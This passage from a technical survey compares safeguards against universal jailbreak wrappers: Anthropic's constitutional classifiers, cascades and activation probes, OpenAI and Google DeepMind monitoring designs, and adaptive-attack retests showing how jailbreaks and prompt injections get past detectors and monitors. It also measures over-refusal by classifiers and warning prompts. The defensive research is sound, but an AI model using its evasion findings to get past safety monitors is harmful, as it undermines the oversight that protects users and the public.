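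Safeguards that use different mechanisms may still fail on the same requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed placed seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, an older open chat model, attacked each one separately and recorded which of 100 harmful requests got through. The safeguards' failures were correlated. However, repeated attacks on the unprotected model also gave correlated results, with a correlation of 0.62, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above that level, so the experiment could not show whether the safeguards shared weaknesses of their own.

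Each added safeguard also brings false positives. Together, the seven blocked 83% of harmless test prompts, more than the 60% Alotaibi and Ahmed had estimated from separate measurements. A majority vote is one way to limit false positives. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that the chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially as classifiers are added, if they fail independently and each is right more often than not. It gives similar bounds for correlated failures.

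Combining different classifiers may stop a wrapper made for other models, but it is a much weaker defence if the attacker can obtain every classifier in the combination and tune a wrapper against all of them. Schaeffer and colleagues needed about as many steps to tune one image against eight models as against one.

Before release, developers can measure transfer using the substitutes an attacker would probably choose: public guard models, the classifier's parent if it is public, and a model trained to imitate the product's harmless answers. The test should use payloads that were not used to develop the wrappers, and should run each payload both with and without a wrapper. Developers should report the average result across wrappers, which covers attackers who cannot try several on the target, and the best result, which covers attackers who can. They should also test the whole pipeline, since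 results for separate components do not combine in any simple way.

Two papers try to use similarity between models for defence. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses similarities in how models behave to predict a new model's attack success rate with fewer test queries, and to give it the defence tuned for the model it most resembles. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) examines whether small models can serve as an early check, because a jailbreak aimed at a large model may also affect a small one and be detectable there. Such a check would miss any wrapper that does not transfer to the small models.

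## How are classifiers built to resist universal wrappers?

Keeping a classifier private, and unlike any public model, makes it harder for an attacker to prepare a wrapper elsewhere. This does little against someone who can develop a wrapper on the real system, so developers also try to train classifiers whose scores hardly change when an attacker wraps a payload. These classifiers can't block so many harmless requests, or use so much computing power, that the product becomes impractical. Anthropic's papers on Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025 and 2026, describe one such attempt in unusual detail.

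### From written rules to training examples

The "constitution" is a list of rules, written in ordinary language, for sorting content into harmful and harmless categories. In Sharma and colleagues' example for chemical weapons, purifying restricted chemicals counts as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry counts as harmless. To cover a new danger, a developer edits the list and generates new training data from it instead of collecting examples by hand.

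A language model without safety training writes the examples. It first produces requests that cover all the categories, then writes both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. Sharma and colleagues call this filtering crucial. One possible reason is that guard models can mistake refusal language for a sign of safety, as Feng and colleagues found.

The next step, augmentation, targets wrappers most directly. The team translated the examples into other languages, paraphrased them and recast them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several changes, while keeping the original labels. The same harmful content then appears in many forms under one label, which makes form less useful for predicting the label. The team also augmented harmless examples, which should help keep the classifier from learning a style as a shortcut, as happened with Karne's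 retrained classifier. Adding more kinds of transformation generally made Anthropic's classifiers more robust.

Anthropic trained its input classifier to block attempts to set up a coded way of communicating, whatever the content, because an output classifier cannot assess an answer that it cannot decode. The input classifier presumably blocks some harmless puzzles too.

The harmless rules help to catch attacks as well as serving ordinary users. Adding the examples generated from them improved robustness by over 40%, probably because developers set the threshold by how much harmless traffic they are willing to block. If ordinary chemistry questions score up to 0.9, the threshold has to be above 0.9, and a wrapper only needs to lower a payload's score to that level. If training lowers the harmless scores to 0.3, developers can lower the threshold too, and the wrapper has to reduce the payload's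 score much further.

Anthropic also trained its first prototype on attacks that a language model had invented, but dropped this material from a later version because the supposedly harmless examples in it were too close to the forbidden categories and confused the training. The classifiers worked best when they started from a model with no safety training. Safety training teaches a model a standard of harm, such as treating all talk of explosives as dangerous, that can conflict with the classifier's written rules.

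### Judging an answer before it is finished

The output classifier has to give a verdict at every token, but each training example has only one label, which applies to the whole answer. Let z_t be the classifier's raw score after token t, and let σ be the logistic function, which converts a score to a probability. The simplest method trains σ(z_t) to match the label at every token. In use, however, the system cannot take back a decision to stop, so what counts is the highest probability reached so far:

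p_t = max over s ≤ t of σ(z_s).

Training on this maximum improved performance but could be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token receives a correction. Sharma and colleagues therefore blended the two:

p_t = (1 − ω) × σ(z_t) + ω × (max over s ≤ t of σ(z_s)).

The value of ω rose steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training, so the classifier learned from every token at first and only later from the maximum.

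Both classifiers performed better when the underlying language model output its verdict as the next word of a text than when an added layer produced a score. The input classifier uses the next-word method, but the output classifier uses the less accurate added layer because it can score each token as it arrives, which makes streaming simpler.

### How the first generation performed

Human red-teamers tested a prototype that was built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and guarded the same model. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated, spending more than 3,000 hours over two months. The top reward for a universal jailbreak was $15,000. None of the 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Because attackers can combine methods, Sharma and colleagues also pooled each participant's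 reports. By this measure, the best participant got six of the ten questions answered in as much detail as an unguarded model gives.

To see which part of the system did the work, the team ran a sample of the red-teamers' prompts through several versions of it.

| System | Prompts that drew a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| No safety training, no classifiers | about 16% |
| Safety training only | about 14% |
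| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The input classifier accounted for most of the improvement. But this prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and a system that refuses that much is harder to attack.

A later system produced the results that made the method look practical. Its classifiers were based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic tested it with automatically generated attacks, including some built from techniques it had kept out of the training data. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. A low average does not rule out a single wrapper that works on everything, so Anthropic also checked for one and found that no single transformation got answers to all ten questions.

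This system raised the refusal rate on Claude's website by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in the 5,000 conversations studied. Anthropic notes that the increase was not statistically significant. The refusal rate also depends on how much the rules cover. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's wider rules, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the classifiers refused about 1.74% of traffic.

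The average rate of wrongly blocked requests across all users can be much lower than the rate for people whose legitimate work is close to what the classifier is meant to block. The chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam-style test, but 26% of those in the much harder GPQA. In real chemistry conversations from WildChat, they blocked 3.4% of the requests that the guarded model had not itself refused. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors at the same level of robustness, so the errors seem to be partly due to small models' weakness in advanced chemistry.

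Running the classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%. In a sample of Claude traffic, an average exchange had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output, so about 97% of the text the two classifiers had to process was input. The trained Haiku classifiers were still cheaper than Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted to act as a classifier, and they caught more attacks and refused less traffic.

Anthropic counts 339 participants who answered at least one of the eight questions in the public contest of February 2025, with over 300,000 chats and roughly 3,700 hours of work between them. No one obtained all eight answers in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. As in the earlier red-teaming, participants had the advantage of learning which answers were detailed enough to count. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live product it could have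 updated them as soon as it noticed a successful attack.

### Reading the answer together with the question

In further testing, Cunningham and colleagues found two weaknesses in the design. It could miss harmful content that an attacker had split into innocent-looking pieces, and harmful answers whose meaning was clear only alongside the request. Both weaknesses arise because one classifier sees only the input and the other sees only the output.

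An exchange classifier closes much of this gap. It first scores the prompt alone, as an input classifier would. Then, as the guarded model writes, it scores each new batch of tokens together with the whole conversation. It can store its internal calculations on the earlier text, so it does not have to reread it each time. Scattered pieces often become recognisable at this point because the guarded model reassembles them to answer. The team used its existing input classifier in this new role and needed no new training method.

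Red-teamers then attacked the old design and the new exchange classifier, both set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. They found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old design and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 could be used to get answers to all eight questions, and participants estimated that these took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one of the exchange classifier's two could be used this way, and it took 100 hours to find. The old design guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4, but Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the difference in models mattered much.

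The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the pair of classifiers it replaced, because a model the size of Haiku now processed the outputs, which a smaller model had processed before.

### Two stages to save money

Most traffic is so plainly harmless that a classifier that uses little compute can clear it, so the later systems screen in two stages, called a cascade. Many false positives are acceptable in the first stage because it sends the exchanges it flags to the second stage instead of blocking them.

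In the version that Cunningham and colleagues tested first, the small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. The cost, as a share of running the large classifier on everything, is therefore

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43,

and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. The whole system cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier. An updated second-stage model would have cut the cost threefold on its own, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade.

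A cascade cannot catch more attacks than its first stage. If the first classifier flags 98% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches 93%, and improving the second classifier cannot raise that above 98%. The team therefore set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of harmful examples from its own red-teaming.

Participants in the bounty programme found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to this system. Experts outside the programme broke the same system with universal jailbreaks, which the paper discloses in a footnote. The programme's rate of vulnerabilities per query is therefore not an upper limit on what a better-equipped attacker could achieve.

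### Probes on the guarded model's activations

A linear probe is cheap because it reuses activations that the guarded model computes anyway. Let ψ_t be the list of the model's activations at token t, taken from all its layers. The probe's score is

z_t = W·ψ_t + b,

where W is a list of learned weights and b a constant. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

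A probe that issues a verdict at every token has many chances to be wrong. If a misleading spike had a one-in-a-million chance of occurring at each token, independently of the others, it would wrongly stop about 0.06% of 600-token answers. That is already more than the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's final system refuses for any reason. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained the probe on the average of its last M scores:

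z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)) / M.

A single spike now has little effect, while harmful content that continues for many tokens still raises the average. A window of 16 tokens worked best, and much longer windows did worse. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because it then only has to store one number instead of 16.

The other change is to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless text, but only one turns harmful. Ordinary training applies each conversation's label, "harmful" or "harmless", to every token in it. If the two kinds of conversation are equally common, the probe learns to assign the shared opening a 0.5 probability of being harmful, even though nothing in it is harmful.

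To avoid this, the team weighted each token by how harmful the probe currently considers it:

w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s/τ)

loss = Σ_t w_t × BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)).

Here y is the label of the whole exchange (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), and BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. The constant τ controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the highest scores, and the team set it to 1.

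Suppose the smoothed scores for three tokens are −4, −4 and +4, so the probe classifies the first two tokens as safe and the last one as harmful.

| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (the danger appears only at the end) | 2.68 | 0.02 |
| Harmless (the last score is a false alarm) | 1.35 | 4.02 |

With equal weights, the loss heavily penalizes the probe for correctly scoring the opening of the harmful exchange as safe. Softmax weights give the two opening tokens less than a thousandth of the total weight, so that penalty almost disappears. The penalty for the false alarm is about three times as large as with equal weights, which suits a system where one flag stops the whole answer. The probe would still incur a large loss if it scored every token in the harmful exchange as safe. If all three scores were −4, the weights would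 be equal and the loss would be 4.02.

The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in its training data. With both changes and activations from every layer, only about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The probe did better than the small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the one built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Leaving out either change or using fewer layers made it worse. The probe also outperformed versions trained on the maximum score, including the gradual blend that Sharma and colleagues used. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did.

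### Why two different classifiers are better than one

In the final system, a probe monitors all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

Keeping the probe's score in the final decision takes no extra compute, since the system has already calculated it, and makes wrappers less effective. A wrapper that lowers the classifier's score by 5 but the probe's by only 1 lowers the combined score by 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 5 = 2.8. Under the earlier assumptions (margins with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the same margin on both classifiers), this wrapper would get 75% of payloads past the classifier alone but only 21% past the combination.

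The benefit depends on the two making different errors. If the errors in both scores have the same variance v, and ρ is the correlation between them, the error in the combined score has a variance of

(0.55² + 0.45² + 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 × ρ) × v = (0.505 + 0.495ρ) × v.

If ρ is 1, combining the scores achieves nothing. If ρ is 0.5, the variance falls by about a quarter. False alarms come from the extreme end of the distribution, where a small reduction in spread has a large effect. With normally distributed errors and an unchanged threshold, a false alarm rate of 0.05% would fall to about 0.007%. The developer could instead use the gain to lower the threshold and catch more attacks.

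Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than the scores of two separately run classifiers did with each other. In line with this, combining the probe with the Haiku classifier reduced successful attacks much more than combining the two separate classifiers. The team chose the best weights for each pair using the test data, which makes the results look slightly better than they should, but equal weights worked almost as well.

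Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's final answer. But in Karne's tests on other models, probes missed most of the softly worded requests that the guarded model went on to answer. A probe that differs from a text classifier can still help it, even if the probe itself is not hard to fool.

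### How much better is the new system?

The table compares the four systems. The 95% intervals, calculated from the published counts, assume that red-teamers find vulnerabilities independently and at a constant rate, as in a Poisson process.

| System | Compute (old design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities / queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries (95% interval) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
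| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 18.7 (10.0 to 32.0) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1 to 32.0) | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9 to 20.5) | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28.1) | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is the best-supported result. The final system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier, and Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

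The gain in robustness is much less certain. The first and last intervals overlap almost completely, consistent with the earlier estimate that chance alone would produce such a gap about 15% of the time. Together, the three systems with exchange classifiers had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the old design's rate. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in their favour about 4% of the time. The counts are therefore moderate evidence that exchange classifiers in general are more robust than the old design, but hardly any evidence that the final system is more robust than the two before it.

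Even the intervals from these calculations are too narrow, because red-teamers' attempts are not independent. Several reports may come from a single discovery.

The conditions also changed between campaigns. For the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues raised the maximum reward to $35,000, paid relatively more for attacks that answered many questions, and gave participants sample questions with their grading rubrics. These changes should have made vulnerabilities easier to find, so the comparison would understate the newer systems' robustness. But participants also no longer had to spend credits on their queries. If that encouraged careless attempts, it would have lowered the rate of vulnerabilities found per query even if the classifier was no better.

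The hours spent are also inconclusive. The only vulnerability found in the final system took 30 hours to find, longer than the quickest discovery on any other system but less than the two-stage cascade's average of 33 hours. The campaign against the final system lasted an estimated 1,736 hours. The paper reports no attack on the final system by the outside experts who broke the two-stage version.

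The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% was a noisy estimate for a system that covered only chemical weapons. The drop would be 97% from the 1.74% that the 2025 method refused under broader rules, but only about a third from the 0.073% that the old design refused when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it. The rebuilt design is the most comparable baseline, which suggests that much of the progress came from better training and calibration before the new architecture was introduced. The final system also refuses slightly more traffic than the two systems before it.

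### Why most flags are false alarms

A refusal rate of 0.05% means the system blocks one exchange in 2,000. The chance that a blocked exchange is harmful depends on how common harmful exchanges are.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, that one in 100,000 is a serious attempt to get help with a weapon, and that the classifier catches 95% of these attempts. There are then 100 such attempts, of which it catches 95. At a flag rate of 0.05%, it flags 5,000 exchanges in total, so 4,905 of them, or 98%, are false alarms. In general,

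share of flags that are correct = (share of traffic that is harmful × share of harmful traffic caught) / flag rate.

| Harmful share of traffic | Harmful exchanges caught | False alarms among 5,000 flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.5 | 99.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95 | 98.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 950 | 81% |

For half the flags to be correct, about one exchange in 3,800 would have to be a serious attempt. Better detection would hardly help, because catching every attempt in the middle row would add only five to the number caught. To make half the flags correct in that row, the developer would have to cut the flag rate by a factor of 26, to about 0.002%, without missing any more attacks.

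The probe would send 550,000 of the 10 million exchanges to the second stage, where the combined score would clear more than 99% of them. If the system instead blocked every exchange the probe flagged, it would block one in 18.

False alarms also fall unevenly, so a company can report a low average rate even if its classifier often flags harmless questions from some chemists. If one exchange in a thousand concerned graduate-level chemistry, and a classifier wrongly flagged 26% of those, as the 2025 system did with GPQA questions, these false alarms would make up 0.026% of all traffic. That is over half of what a 0.05% false-alarm rate allows.

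Closing an innocent customer's account is much worse than ending one answer because of a false alarm. A single flag is too weak a reason to close an account, so a company needs other evidence, such as a pattern of flags on the same account.

### Designs at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI also screens in stages, but its first stage checks only the topic of a conversation, while Anthropic's looks directly for harm and jailbreaks. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published with the model in August 2025, describes a fast classifier that decides whether a conversation concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model determines which category of biological threat the content falls into, if any, and whether the user may see it.

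Recognising a topic is easier than recognising intent, and a wrapper that makes a request sound innocent does not change the request's subject. The drawback of screening by topic is that every ordinary biology question goes to the second stage, which uses more compute. A wrapper that hides the subject could also keep a request from reaching that stage, although the system checks tool calls and the final answer as well as the user's message.

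OpenAI published error rates for both stages. Recall is the share of relevant cases that a classifier catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

| Stage | Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Separate biology from other conversations | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Separate dangerous biology from the rest | 83.8% | 64.7% |

If the two stages missed cases independently, the system would catch about 80% (0.96 × 0.838). This is only a rough guide, because OpenAI tested the stages on different data and chose especially hard cases for the monitor, including attacks that had evaded an earlier version. The precision figures do not apply to real traffic, where dangerous requests are much rarer than in a test set. That lowers precision, but most harmless requests are much easier to recognise, which raises it.

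Outside testers also attacked the GPT-5 safeguards. On a platform run by Gray Swan, participants made 28,367 attempts, which produced 277 high-quality jailbreak reports. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and concluded that its monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two were grading mistakes. Checking a monitor against existing attacks is a weaker test than letting people design attacks to beat it. FAR.AI spent 80 hours on the system and found one general-purpose technique that defeated some layers. It also found a possible route past the monitoring, but that route produced much worse answers. It found no attack that evaded every layer and still drew high-quality answers.

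OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also introduces classifiers that read the guarded model's activations. They cover the two larger models in that family and can intervene while an answer is being written. According to the security company NeuralTrust, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block or resume it. The pause lets the first check be sensitive without wrongly blocking many answers, much as escalation does in Anthropic's cascade.

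OpenAI also used over 700,000 hours of GPU time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. It reports that the cybersecurity safeguards for its flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. It concedes that they can hinder harmless users, who can retry a blocked request on a less capable model. But without a refusal rate for ordinary traffic, nobody can tell how much of the increase comes from better detection and how much from a lower threshold for blocking.

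OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra can refuse a wider range of requests from people whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. The base-rate formula supports this approach. If harmful requests are 100 times as common in one group of users as in the rest, the classifier's flag on a request from that group is far more likely to be correct, and a stricter limit there blocks fewer harmless requests for each attack it stops. This works only if OpenAI identifies the group accurately.

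Google DeepMind uses probes in the public versions of Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied how well probes detect attempts to misuse the model for cyberattacks. Like Anthropic, they got the best accuracy for little computation by pairing a probe with a language model, but they gave that model written instructions, whereas Anthropic trained a classifier. They also found that existing kinds of probe generalized poorly from short inputs to long ones, which matters because attackers can make wrappers as long as they like. New probe designs fixed this problem, but handling the full range of real conditions also required more varied training data.

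Anthropic's published comparison of probes provides little evidence about this problem, because Cunningham and colleagues cut every exchange in it to at most 20,000 tokens. The average Claude exchange in the 2025 sample was already about that long.

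## Which defences fail once the attacker adapts to them?

Researchers often test a new defence only on published jailbreaks. They run these against a model with and without the defence, and report how far the success rate falls. Many papers have treated such results as evidence that a defence is robust in general. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of detectors that read a model's internal activations, states that it covers only published jailbreaks from an attacker who does not adjust to the detector, and leaves adaptive attackers to other work.

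### Why old attacks flatter a defence

An adaptive attacker uses whatever works best against a defence, while a fixed list contains only what somebody thought of earlier. If each term below is the share of payloads on which the attack succeeds, then

best wrapper on the list ≤ best possible wrapper ≤ best text for each payload separately.

The danger of reuse depends on how well the best single wrapper works across many payloads. A test on a list of wrappers understates this, because it covers only the wrappers on the list. An adaptive test may overstate it, because many such tests search for a new text for every payload.

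A low success rate on a list of attacks may not be due to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no added defence. They first tried a standard prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, and it never succeeded. Attacks developed against the model itself succeeded in 75% of the test cases. Someone who added a useless defence to this model could therefore have truthfully reported a success rate of zero on the standard attack.

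### The precedent from image classifiers

Research on image classifiers had the same problem several years earlier. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Attacks on images usually follow the gradient, and seven of the defences made it missing, random or useless. The standard attacks then failed, but altered images that could fool the classifier still existed. When the researchers adapted their attacks, they beat six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

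The defence that best withstood attack was a form of adversarial training, in which developers generate new attacks against the network throughout its training and teach it to classify them correctly. On CIFAR-10, that network classified 47% of attacked images correctly, while an ordinary network classifies about 95% of unaltered images correctly.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a test is too weak. For example, attackers with full access to a network should never do worse than attackers without it. If they do, the attack is probably failing because of technical problems that another attacker could fix.

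By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test by their designers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) selected thirteen of these defences and got past them all. Designers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without changing it to fit their own. The team's attacks were simpler than the designers', but no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that people have to tailor adaptive tests to each defence and cannot fully automate them.

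### What an adaptive test requires

Testers need to know how the defence works, since a real attacker may find out. Nasr and colleagues used an automated search to attack MELON, a defence that runs an AI agent a second time to check for hidden instructions. The search succeeded 76% of the time when they didn't use knowledge of MELON's design and 95% when they did.

An automated attack also needs a score that tracks real success, because it tries many texts and keeps those that score best. Tramèr and colleagues found that many designers had used scores that an attack could maximise without fooling the classifier, which made their defences look strong. A poor score can also make a defence look weak. One of Nasr and colleagues' automated attackers learned to raise its score in a way that revealed nothing about the defence, so the team checked successful attacks by hand.

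Testers should also state the attacker's budget. *Fair ASR* (2026) reports that many comparisons don't control for it. Alotaibi and Ahmed used two attacks on the same unprotected model. One tried about 720 texts per payload and succeeded on 74% of payloads, while the other tried about 24 and succeeded on 22%. The attacks also differed in method, so the budget may not explain the whole gap.

Human testers find attacks that automated searches miss. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them within 800 queries. The comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, one did better than the search, succeeding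 in 75%, and two did worse. The organisers had not told participants that a defence might be present, so better-informed people might have done better.

Expertise helps even when nobody adapts an attack to a particular model. Timm and colleagues found that 63 of 1,000 random combinations of known techniques were universal against Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, compared with 385 of 500 combinations chosen by an experienced red-teamer. Even the red-teamer's combinations included none that were universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But the team left out attacks that search against the live model, and these can be especially effective against the most robust targets.

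*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, recommends testing a defence both on known attacks that its designers held back and on new attacks aimed at it. The held-back attacks test whether the defence generalises across a stated range, while the new ones test whether it has removed a weakness or only blocked some ways of exploiting it.

### Twelve defences retested

Nasr and colleagues retested twelve defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The table shows the results for seven of them on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as an agent. The median number of queries covers only successful searches.

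| Defence | Standard attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median queries to success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
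| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON (second run) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard and MELON stopped every standard attack, but the adaptive search beat both in most cases. PIGuard still gave the most protection, but it cut the agent's useful work by nearly half. Some defences helped more on GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting reduced the adaptive attack's success rate from 75% to 47% and PIGuard reduced it to 49%. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger search to beat these defences too.

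The other five defences did no better. Adaptive attacks succeeded on 98% of harmful requests against RPO, an optimised warning prompt, and on 100% against Circuit Breakers, which retrains a model to disrupt its internal processing of harmful requests. StruQ and MetaSecAlign, which train models to ignore injected instructions, failed in 100% and 96% of cases respectively. Data Sentinel, which checks whether an input distracts a model from a secret task, also failed to stop the attacks.

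These results are only indirect evidence about universal wrappers. Ten of the twelve defences address prompt injection, and only RPO and Circuit Breakers address jailbreaks. The four detectors check for hidden instructions, not for harmful requests. In the agent tests, the search also developed a separate text for each case and used the detectors' confidence scores, which users of a commercial product can rarely see.

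### How the main families work

Alotaibi and Ahmed's 2026 experiment on Vicuna 7B is more relevant because it tests safeguards against harmful requests. One attack reuses an old wrapper unchanged. Another adapts to each safeguard by recombining ready-made framing sentences around the request, and a third uses a language model to reword the prompt. The table shows the share of attempts that drew a harmful answer and the share of 100 harmless prompts that went unanswered.

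| Safeguard | Old wrapper | Recombined framing | Rewording | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Filter for improbable text | 0% | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Voting over altered copies | 5% | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Warning prompt | 13% | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Probe on a middle layer | 29% | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Guard model | 0% | 3% | 19% | 26% |

The searches against safeguards started from texts that had already worked on the unprotected model, which gave the attacker a small advantage. This is why a safeguard can appear slightly worse than no safeguard.

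A filter for improbable text measures how surprising a language model finds the words. For n tokens, the usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)).

Perplexity is 20 if the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, and 5,000 if it gives each a probability of 1/5,000, as it might for a random-looking string. The filter blocks text whose perplexity is above a threshold, so it works only if wrappers look like gibberish. It caught every prompt with the old wrapper but none of the 100 prompts with readable framing. Such a filter takes little compute, and it may still help by forcing attackers to write text that a better classifier can analyse.

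In a paraphrasing defence, another model rewrites a request before the guarded model sees it. This should break a wrapper that depends on exact characters or unusual word order, but one that works through its meaning, such as a fictional setting, can survive a faithful rewrite. A looser rewrite may remove the setting but also change harmless requests, especially those involving code or quotations. In the tests reported in *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), such a step never reduced altered requests to one standard form, and the paper warns defenders to measure how often theirs does.

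Voting also relies on wrappers being fragile. The system makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and follows the majority of the answers. Some versions have a mathematical guarantee, within limits. If each of five copies independently draws a harmful answer with probability 0.2, a majority will be harmful only 6% of the time. But voting makes a robust attack more reliable, since a probability of 0.8 for each copy produces a harmful majority 94% of the time.

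This may explain why results differed between models. On the same prompts, which came from the search against the voting system, voting reduced attack success on Vicuna from 74% to 60%. On Llama 2 7B, success was 42% without voting and 53% with it, though that increase could be due to chance.

A warning prompt tells the guarded model to be careful and relies on it giving that instruction more weight than the wrapper. The warning had no effect on the larger search, but it cut the success rate of rewording, which had a much smaller budget, from 22% to 7%. However, it also made the model refuse many harmless requests. On a separate set of 400 prompts designed to reveal excessive caution, refusals rose from 16% to 86%.

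Training on known attacks relies on the model generalising from them to new ones. Nasr and colleagues' figures allow a direct comparison between Llama 3.3 70B and MetaSecAlign, a version fine-tuned in this way. The training cut the standard attack's success rate from 35% to 5%, but the adaptive attack's only from 100% to 96%. It did slow the adaptive attack's search, raising the median from 14 to 37 queries. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* reports 100% success against R2D2, a model trained to resist one well-known attack.

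Separate detectors gave the most mixed results. Alotaibi and Ahmed's eight-billion-parameter guard model cut the success rate of recombined framing from 74% to 3%, but that of rewording only from 22% to 19%. They stress that over 80% of the rewording attempts failed against the guard, but 78% failed with no safeguard.

This result is more encouraging for defence against universal wrappers than it looks. The framing sentences did not depend on the payload, and the guard classified them as part of a jailbreak. The attack that beat the guard reworded the payload, so its texts could not simply be reused for other requests. However, an attacker can automate the rewording, and the framing attack used only 30 sentences. Anthropic's classifiers have withstood much longer attacks by people, but they are more elaborate than this guard.

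Defences based on internal representations monitor or change a model's activations. They rely on the assumption that an attacker cannot draw out a harmful answer without leaving a recognisable trace. Alotaibi and Ahmed's middle-layer probe blocked 89% of plain harmful requests to Vicuna but none of the adaptive attacks. On Llama 2, a similar probe blocked 48 of 100 attacked prompts, but the same kind of attack had succeeded on only one of those 48 requests when the model was unprotected.

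JBShield, another defence of this kind, blocks a prompt when it detects both a "toxic" signal and a "jailbreak" signal. Its designers reported that no attack succeeded in some settings. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) adapted an attack to the detector on Llama 3 8B and succeeded 46% of the time on average. Against a version that alters the model's activations, they succeeded up to 31% of the time. How much JBShield still helps depends on how often the same attack would succeed against the unprotected model.

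### Is a higher cost enough?

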